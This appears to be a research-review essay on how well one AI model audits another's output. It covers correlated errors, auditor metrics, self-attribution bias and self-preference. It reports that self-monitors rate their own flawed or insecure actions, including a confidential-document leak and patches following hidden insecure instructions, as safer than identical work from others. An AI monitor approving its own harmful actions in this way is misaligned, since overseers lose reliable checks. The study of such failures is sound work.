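# How far a separately prompted model can audit another model's output

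## What a separately prompted audit is and how its success is measured

In a separately prompted audit, one AI model checks the work of another. The *worker* can be a plain language model or an agent that also runs commands and edits files. It receives a request and produces an *artifact*, such as a program or a report. The *auditor*, a model with its own instructions, reads the artifact and either accepts it or lists its faults. The worker and auditor often run on the same *foundation model*, the trained network that turns a prompt into text.

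*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) describes the worker and the auditor as two functions. The worker maps a problem *x* to a solution *y*. The auditor maps the pair (*x*, *y*) to 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". Researchers separately establish whether *y* is actually correct, using an answer key or the rules of the task. In ordinary use nobody has the key, which is why an auditor is needed.

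Software companies already use models to review model-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) inside the company. OpenAI also has a model review every internal pull request, and trained that reviewer as part of its coding model gpt-5-codex. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes OpenAI's code generator and reviewer as parts of the same Codex model.

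### What two instances of one model share

Two instances of the same foundation model run on the same weights, the numbers set during training. They therefore share the knowledge and gaps left by the training data, as well as habits such as how they read an ambiguous phrase or which edge cases they forget. But they can have different conversations, instructions, information and tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main session can hand a task to a "subagent", which has its own context window (the text the model can see), system prompt, tools and permissions, and can optionally run on a different model.

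Anthropic's guide to good practice with Claude Code recommends such a subagent as "an independent check" on long unattended work, because it sees only the changed code and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the change. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* goes further, saying that a subagent does not inherit the main conversation's "blind spots". This is true of assumptions the worker picked up during the conversation, but not of blind spots in the weights, which the two share. The subagent is called "independent" only because it does not see the conversation, and this use of the word is common.

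Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that people treat independence as a yes-or-no property when it comes in degrees. Two systems can have in common the foundation model, the data behind its fine-tuning, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting, and each common component is a way for both to fail together. The arithmetic is short. Let worker and auditor each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

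Pr(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the worker and the auditor each miss a fault with probability *p* = 0.2, both miss it 4% of the time when their misses are unrelated. This rises to 12% when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, and to 20% when ρ is 1, in which case the auditor catches nothing the worker missed. A *shared error* is a mistake that the worker makes and the auditor overlooks for the same reason.

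The correlation ρ between two models has to be measured, because a list of their components does not determine it. Even models with no component in common can fail together, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall a software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which twenty-seven programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

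### What a designer can separate

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) names four of the things a designer can change. *Context independence* means that the auditor cannot see the conversation that produced the artifact. *Temporal independence* means that it reviews in a single pass, with no memory of earlier review rounds on the same artifact. *Structural independence* means that it is not placed below the worker in a hierarchy, where it might defer to the worker. *Model independence* means that it is a different model, typically from another developer, though Song notes that this does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. The first three terms come from Song's earlier preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, but the terms are usable even if the preprints' results are wrong.

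Subordination is the least obvious entry on that list because an agent's deference looks like agreement in the record. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines AI agents in delegated audit work and warns that when an agent defers to a reviewer's unsupported opinion, the two no longer provide separate checks. Two agents that review each other can converge in the same way.

A designer can change two more things while keeping the same model in the same fresh session. One is the question put to the auditor. "Find any bugs" and "list every point where this program departs from the request" are different tasks, and a model may do well at one and badly at the other. The wording also affects how many problems an auditor reports. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

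Audits also differ in the evidence the auditor sees. It may see the artifact alone, the artifact with the original request, the worker's summary of what it did, or raw evidence such as files, measurements and test results that do not pass through the worker's account. Song covers one of these choices, withholding the request, under the term *information restriction*. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade evidence by who could have altered it, and they give the lowest grade to an agent's own account. They also grade who controls the auditor and how far its components overlap with the worker's, and the lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. If an auditor from a rival developer reads only the worker's own account, the audit gets a zero. The rule rests on argument and nobody has measured it, but it prevents strong separation in one respect from making up for weak separation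 in another.

It is hard to change only one thing about an auditor. When Song moved the audit into a fresh session, the auditor lost access to the request as well as the conversation, which are two separate changes. When he swapped the model, the system instructions and the auditor's general capability changed too. He says that none of his comparisons isolates model independence, and his best different-model auditor did not differ significantly from a same-model one in a fresh session. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in company systems with several agents, comes closer to changing only the model. It ran its auditor in turn on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, over the same 100 bundles of records, and held the instructions, tools and reasoning effort fixed, but the models still differ in skill as well as in origin.

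### Measuring an auditor

Suppose a worker delivers 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A selective auditor flags 150 outputs, of which 60 are wrong and 90 are right. A second auditor approves all 1,000.

| Measure | How to compute it | Selective auditor | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 60% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | approved wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 40% | 100% |
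| False alarm rate | flagged right outputs ÷ all right outputs | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all flagged outputs | 40% | undefined |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 48% | 0% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 87% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of right outputs approved | 75% | 50% |

The auditor that approves everything has the higher accuracy because 90% of the outputs were right to begin with. F1 ranks the selective auditor higher only because the table treats "wrong" as the class to find. If "right" is that class instead, the approve-everything auditor has an F1 of about 95%, against 93% for the selective one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both measures because they change with the proportion of wrong outputs, and F1 also because it depends on an arbitrary choice of label.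 It recommends balanced accuracy or, equivalently, Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false alarm rate (0.5 for the selective auditor and 0 for the one that approves everything).

When two workers are compared by an auditor's approval rate, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*, so with the selective auditor a ten-point gap in quality appears as a five-point gap. A biased approval rate can be corrected only if *J* is not zero. The selective auditor approves 85% of the outputs, while 90% are right. If *q* is the true share of right outputs, then 0.85 = 0.90*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind, with the two error rates estimated from examples that people have labelled. No correction exists for the auditor that approves everything, because its approval rate is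 100% whatever the value of *q*.

Balanced accuracy gives false acceptances and false alarms the same weight, which suits Collot and colleagues' purpose of comparing models. But for someone deciding whether to release a payment system, one false acceptance may be worse than fifty false alarms, so the two rates are better reported separately.

Some auditors give a score instead of a verdict, for instance a suspicion from 0 to 100. Each threshold for flagging an output has its own recall and false alarm rate, and plotting recall against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong outputs score 80 and 40, and three right ones score 60, 20 and 10, the wrong output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is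 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An auditor with a good AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen.

Lu and colleagues measure how much the worker benefits from the audit by *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted outputs that are right minus the share of all outputs that are right. This difference is the improvement to expect if the worker keeps producing new attempts until the auditor accepts one. The selective auditor accepts 850 outputs, 810 of them right, so the share rises from 90% to about 95.3%, a gain of about 5.3 percentage points. The approve-everything auditor has a gain of zero.

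Model judges can approve nearly everything they review. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Accuracy hid this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

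An auditor can also fail by rejecting correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check solutions. On one type of task, the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol let through none of the attacks but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects similar pairs of figures for models that check answers. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another, tested on a different set of answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Quoting only one figure from a pair would make an auditor look much better or worse than it is.

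Published studies use some terms differently, so their figures need careful reading. In Lu and colleagues' work, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the auditor accepted. In Song's, it is a complaint that matches no known fault, which is nearly the opposite. Song's auditors listed faults in 30 artifacts containing 150 planted errors. His recall is therefore the share of planted errors found, and an auditor that reported a genuine fault nobody had planted lowered its precision.

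*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring an auditor's false acceptance rate on the worker's own wrong outputs, because testing on errors from another source measures the wrong thing. An auditor could catch 90% of planted typos and still approve nearly every mistake that its own foundation model tends to make. Applying a rate measured on one worker to another assumes that the auditor misses both workers' mistakes equally often.

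### An example: the refund deadline

In an invented example, a shop asks for code that allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery". The worker writes a function that counts 30 days from the order date instead. It also writes tests to check that an order placed 29 days ago gets a refund and one placed 31 days ago does not. Every test passes because the tests repeat the same misreading.

A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 9 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The request entitles her to a refund because only 27 days have passed since delivery, but the code rejects her claim because it counts 35 days from the order date.

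The shop now wants an audit. It could have the same model review the code in a fresh session, or review it several times. It could tell the auditor not to defer to anyone, or use another developer's model. It could also reword the question, or give the auditor something other than the code and its passing tests. Which of these would expose the mistake?

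## What a fresh context removes

The shop's simplest serious option is to open a new session, paste in the refund code and ask the same model to check it. Asking "is this right?" at the end of the conversation in which the worker wrote the code would be even easier. But the auditor's context window would then also contain the reasoning in which the worker changed "30 days of delivery" to 30 days from the order date, and the finished function would appear as the model's own earlier reply.

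A language model writes by continuing the text in its context window, so when it reviews its own work in the same conversation, its earlier decisions influence the verdict. If it has counted days from the order date throughout the conversation, it has to contradict all of that text to count from the delivery date in its review. Psychologists call the influence of an early figure or decision on later judgment *anchoring*, and researchers use the same word for models.

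How much a new session, or *fresh context*, helps depends on why models go easy on their own work in the first place.

### Self-correction without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the apparent gains from having models review their own answers depended on the answer key. Earlier experiments had reported such gains, about 15% on one set of common-sense questions, which suggested that a second session was unnecessary. But they used the key to end the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

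Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review their answer without an answer key, and then answer again with the review in context. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. None of the four models improved on any of the benchmarks, and rewording the request for a review did not help.

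Leniency explains only part of a model's failure to audit its own answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change one, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An auditor like that both accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But the models may have lacked the knowledge to find the mistakes, or they may have had it and failed to use it on their own answers. A fresh context could help only in the second case.

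### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated the two explanations by putting the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and added that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the model had to continue its own reply, which already began with "the answer is 3". A model that corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply evidently knows enough to correct both.

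Tsui's measure of the gap is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is its relative loss of accuracy when errors that Tsui inserted appear in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer after 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but after only 28 of the same 100 in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, which is easy to misread as the share of their own mistakes that the models overlook.

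The table shows how often the 14 models went on to reach the right answer, on average.

| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the wrong answer remained in the context as the model's own. Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to fine-tune models. These consist almost entirely of polished answers, and the median example contains no "wait", "but" or "however" marking a correction. The median counts were 30 and 170 in two collections of text from reasoning models. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those collections,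 its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length before answering had a small or sometimes negative blind spot.

Tsui also searched the internal activity of two small models for a pattern that distinguishes an error in the model's reply from the same error in the user's message. Subtracting that pattern while the Llama model processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%. The model's treatment of an error therefore depends in part on whether the error appears in its own turn or the user's. This does not show that the model recognizes its own authorship. Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, because the design cannot separate the role from the position of the text.

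The large gains in the table come from errors that somebody else inserted. Errors that models make on their own are harder for them to correct. Tsui moved wrong answers that three small models had given into the user's message, and the models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to fix. In the remaining cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge, or had it but didn't draw on it when the answer appeared in the new position. This test is closer to a fresh-context audit than tests with inserted errors are, because the auditor also sees the worker's real mistakes as outside material. The auditor's job is somewhat easier, since it can flag an answer without being able to correct it, and larger models may do better than these.

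### Self-attribution bias

Tsui's models continued a reply that had already gone wrong. An auditor more often judges finished work, which is the case Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They define the bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

The study varied where in a conversation the model rated a patch (a change to existing code). In the same-turn format, the user asked the model to write a patch and rate it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating of "the above patch". In the baseline, the user pasted the same patch into a new context as a proposal, without attributing it to anyone. The reported number of models is ten, but the study lists eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku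 to GPT-5.

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate how likely their patches were to be correct on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects whose test suites decide whether a patch works. In a second task, they hid instructions in code comments for the worker to do something insecure, kept only the patches in which it had obeyed, and asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the patch. They also used 200 written computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company mailbox from which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

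On code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. Given a failing patch and a working one, the auditor therefore ranks them wrongly in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new context and about 11 of 100 in the same turn. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, the developer could have corrected for it by moving the threshold.

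The bias also affected approvals and risk ratings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a hidden insecure instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the conversation showed the leak as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, though not in every setting.

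Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, but on a task where they could backtrack in the middle of an answer, which is common in their training data. Rating a finished patch is a separate act, and the habit of backtracking may not carry over to it. Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of more reasoning on only one model and one task.

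### Why fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Developers usually test whether a model can monitor itself by showing it a collection of good and bad actions and counting its mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that this overrates the monitor, because a model's bias toward its own output is strongest on what it has just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, even though both presented the patches as Sonnet's own. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 in those formats on the same kind of patches, which it had written itself.

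That comparison changes the auditor as well as the authorship, so it would not be conclusive by itself. Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches in many combinations, and ratings were inflated mainly when the auditor and the worker were the same model. This is evidence against the idea that the follow-up question simply makes auditors more lenient, since that would raise the ratings of every model's patches.

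Suppose a developer finds that bad patches in a fixed set of examples nearly always score below 5, and sets the monitor to block anything below that score. In use, the model's own bad patches may score 6 or 7 and go through, and the developer could not have predicted this from the earlier test. Khullar and colleagues advise moving the record and the action into a new context, although the follow-up format is easy to build and can reuse computation already done for the conversation.

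The pattern has exceptions. In the written computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably even though none of the actions came from the model under test. The experiments also used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how large the bias becomes after hours of work in one session, when earlier parts of the conversation may survive only as a summary.

### Telling the auditor who wrote the artifact

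Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate a patch more favourably when told that they wrote it. In the new-context format, each model rated insecure patches it had written, with prompts that attributed the patch to that model, attributed it to another model, or gave no author. Each model's average risk ratings across these prompts usually stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own earlier turn lowered the ratings far more.

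Chae, Kim and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in August 2026, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To keep any trace of a model's writing style out of the material being judged, they had ten models each repeatedly pick 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

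Judges scored work 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled "own" than when it was labelled "other", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled "own" and lower scores to work labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised scores for "own" but did not reliably lower them for "other", GPT-5.5 did the reverse, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label. Without labels, the judges showed no significant preference for their own selections once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

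The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5% of its range, and 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7%. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 2% of the range. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of labels weak because they compared it with the much larger effect of the conversation. Chae and colleagues compared it with zero and had thousands of ratings, so they could show that a small shift was real.

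The kind of material being judged may explain some of the remaining difference. An auditor can point to the fault in an insecure patch, but little in a list of story ingredients settles whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, so a label can sway that score more easily. This is only a guess, and Chae and colleagues say they have not tested tasks with verifiable answers. The research proposals complicate it, because the "own" label slightly lowered their feasibility scores while raising those for novelty and excitement. The studies also used different generations of models.

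Someone building an auditor needs a different remedy for each effect. Leaving the author out of the prompt removes the label and has no drawback. It cannot undo the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured in a continuing conversation, because there the model's earlier turn shows who wrote the output even without a label.

### A trial of review in a fresh session

Ratings of single patches are some distance from ordinary review, where an auditor has to find the faults in a whole document. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared review sessions on that task in March. The material consisted of ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions:

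- in the session that had produced the artifact;
- a second time in that session, with the first review in view;
- in a fresh session, with the artifact and the original request;
- in a fresh session, with the artifact alone.

Three runs of each condition over 30 artifacts make 360 sessions.

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session with the artifact alone beat all the others. Song's later reanalysis found only a statistically insignificant 1.5-point gain in F1 over a single same-session review (28.6% against 27.1%). The fresh auditor raised fewer complaints that matched no planted error, but it also found slightly fewer of the planted errors (27.1% against 28.3%). The reanalysis did confirm its advantage over the second review in the old session, which had an F1 of 21.7%.

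The reanalysis left out one same-session run because Song could not confirm that its findings were unedited model output. Most of them appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the gain over a single same-session review would have counted as significant, so the result is weak evidence either way.

The reviews also differed in language, which makes them harder to compare. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artifacts, while the fresh-session reviews were in English. Reviewing in English may help the model. But the program that matched complaints to planted errors compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews caught.

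The planted errors also make this a poor test of self-attribution bias, because somebody added them on purpose and they did not come from the reasoning in the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest on the model's own actions and often weak or absent on other actions. This suggests that Song's design would tend to understate how much a fresh session helps with natural mistakes, though the size of the effect is unknown. Song reused the same 30 artifacts in a later comparison of different models, so that comparison has the same problem.

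### What stays the same in a new session

A fresh context removes the reasoning that the auditor might anchor on and, as long as the prompt does not put them back, the signs that the artifact is the auditor's own. It also shortens the input. Song puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and a review session at about 5,000, and cites work showing that models become less reliable as their input grows. None of the experiments above measures how much of the benefit comes from length alone.

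A fresh context leaves the model's weights unchanged, along with their gaps and habits. Tsui divides self-correction into the knowledge needed to find an error, the role in which the error appears, and a trigger such as "Wait" that prompts a second look. A new session changes the role but not the other two.

During the preparation of Song's paper, a fresh context did not remove the habit of accepting references without question. One session drafted the text, and a fresh one reviewed it and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. But the reviewer accepted the reference list, in which 7 of 15 entries had wrong or invented author names, even though it had no earlier conversation that could have led it to trust them. Another fresh session found the bad names when it was asked to verify the references.

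In the refund case, whether a fresh auditor catches the misreading depends largely on where it came from. If the user and the worker had spent the morning on order records, the order date may have carried over into the code. A fresh auditor that sees the request and the code then has a fair chance of noticing that they disagree. But if the model tends to count return periods from the purchase, the auditor has the same tendency in a new session. It can read "within 30 days of delivery" and still approve the code, just as the small models in Tsui's test left most of their own mistakes uncorrected even when the mistakes appeared in someone else's message.

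## Errors that a second instance of the same model still accepts

Hiding the conversation and the author removes only some of a model's leniency toward its own work. In the most direct test, six models each checked wrong answers from all six, and every model accepted its own mistakes more readily than the others'.

### Six models check one another's mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can judge their own answers. They used six open models of a few billion parameters each and five sets of medical questions, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. A model first answered a question. The same model then received the image, the question and the answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

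On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The balanced accuracies in the study's main table imply that they accepted about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones (the table's average differs slightly from the headline figure). The difference between these two rates, Youden's *J*, is about 0.11, close to the 0 expected of an auditor that ignores the answer.

These rates come from small models examining medical images. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on samples of medical images than on samples of general ones, so the 71% rate is not a good estimate of how often a large model would approve bugs in its own code.

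A high false acceptance rate also doesn't show that a model favours its own mistakes, since an auditor that approves everything accepts other models' mistakes too. Jin and colleagues therefore collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had each model judge all of them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Each verdict used the same prompt in a fresh context, and the auditor never saw which model had written the answer.

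### Separating a lenient auditor from a persuasive error

If auditor A accepts 75% of its own errors and 50% of auditor B's, A may favour its own errors, or A's errors may be more convincing. We can distinguish these explanations using B's verdicts. If B also accepts 75% of A's errors and 50% of its own, A's errors are more convincing to both auditors. If B instead accepts 50% of A's errors and 75% of its own, each model is favouring its own errors. General leniency can't explain this second pattern, because a lenient auditor would accept more of both models' errors.

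Jin and colleagues made this comparison for all six models at once with a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form, it is

log-odds of acceptance = auditor + worker + dataset + own-error term + question effects.

The auditor term measures how lenient a model is in general, and the worker term measures how convincing a model's errors are to all auditors. Each auditor also has a separate own-error term, which applies only when the auditor and worker are the same model. The question effects adjust for questions on which wrong answers are easy to accept, including those that are difficult for one particular auditor. They are "random" effects, meaning that the regression pulls each estimate toward the average when there is little data for it.

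The regression gives the own-error term as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% acceptance rate has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 3 triples those odds, which raises the acceptance rate to 75%. The same ratio raises a 20% rate to 43%, but a 90% rate only to 96%, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

| Auditor | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval | A 50% acceptance rate would become |
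|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |

The last column applies to a question on which the auditor would accept another model's wrong answer half the time. The difference in acceptance rates is smaller over a whole set of questions, because an auditor accepts almost any answer to some questions and almost none to others, and multiplying the odds barely changes the acceptance rate in either case.

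### Own errors and own answers

The table measures *own-error acceptance*, a model's extra tendency to approve wrong answers that it produced itself. *Self-preference* is broader, because it includes any case where a model rates its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, whether they are right or wrong. A model that rates its own correct essay above someone else's correct essay distorts a ranking, but self-preference lets mistakes through an audit only when the model's own answers are wrong.

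Jin and colleagues tested whether models accept their own errors only because they favour their own answers in general. They drew 1,200 answers, half of them right, in equal numbers from every model and dataset, and had all six models judge them afresh. On average, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The models therefore favoured their own answers in general, but more strongly when those answers were wrong.

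The 7.1-point difference between those two figures has a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0. Much of the difference comes from Gemma-4, which favoured its own wrong answers by 36.0 points and its own right ones by 10.0. Without Gemma-4, the average difference would be about 3.3 points. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, and no single model's difference in odds was significant once the study corrected for testing six models. There is therefore strong evidence that models accept their own errors more often, but much weaker evidence that this goes beyond a general preference for their own answers.

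### Two explanations of self-preference

Jin and colleagues do not identify what causes own-error acceptance. Earlier work on self-preference offers two candidates, recognition and familiarity.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles. They reported that the better a model was at telling its own summaries from other texts, the more it tended to prefer them. A model might favour a text because it recognises it as its own, even when no author is named.

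A judge can favour text that is familiar to it without recognizing the text as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri explored this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) using *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. If a model gives every word in a text a probability of one in four, given the words before it, the text has a perplexity of 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity under that model, because the model generated words to which it assigned high probability. According to a summary of the results in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and model judges rated low-perplexity texts more highly than people did. Such a judge would favour any text that resembles its own writing, even if a person or another model wrote it.

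The familiarity account fits some later findings better than self-recognition does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. These judges had no text of their own to recognize, though they could have mistaken another model's text for their own.

Removing the author's name from the prompt doesn't help much on either account. The recognizable or familiar features are in the text itself.

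### Self-preference in current models

Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference on 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Eight models each answered every question, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. For every answer, the study calculated

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

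A lower rank is better, so a positive result means a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. All eight judges rank the same text, so writing better answers does not raise a model's result.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Its results imply that it ranked its own answer at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked it at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's gap was only 0.97 places, but it had almost no room to be larger, because the model nearly always ranked its own answer first and the other judges placed that answer at about 2.0.

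The effect did not depend on the scoring criteria. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and asked for a ranking on overall quality, the effect averaged 1.26 places. Naming the model behind every answer reduced the effect by 0.09 places. In contrast, the label "your own selection" raised scores in the study by Chae and colleagues. The results may differ because Ansari and colleagues gave only model names, and a judge can't use a name to identify its own answer unless it recognizes the name as its own. The names may also have prompted the judges to compensate for the bias.

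Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the models or the other judges ranked the answers better. A model may also favour its own answer because it applies the same standards when writing and ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might put more weight than the others on a direct recommendation. The measure can't distinguish such a difference in standards from bias.

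In other tests, some models rate their own work too low. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 100 everyday requests to 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

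Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results also depend on which models scored the answers as equally good. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.66), and a judge with different standards could reject its own answer for a fault that the scoring models gave little weight. Still, a developer can't assume that a same-model judge favors its own work, or correct for such a bias by subtracting a fixed amount. For auditing, it matters more what the judge does when the model's own answer is wrong.

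### The objection from hard questions

A judge that ranks answers at random can appear to favour its own. This may explain part of the result for the two Qwen models in Ansari and colleagues' test. The Qwen models' answers came near the bottom, with average ranks of 6.5 and 7.0 out of 8. Random ranking would give every answer an average rank of 4.5, which would move the Qwen answers up. It can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because Sol's answers already had an average rank of 4.3.

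*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) extends this objection to much of the earlier research. Those studies had judges choose between their own answer and another model's. To separate bias from merit, some looked only at cases in which the judge's answer was wrong or worse and the other was right or better, and counted every vote for the judge's own answer as harmful self-preference. But a model that has just failed a question is likely to be a poor judge of answers to it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the study will count this as 50% self-preference.

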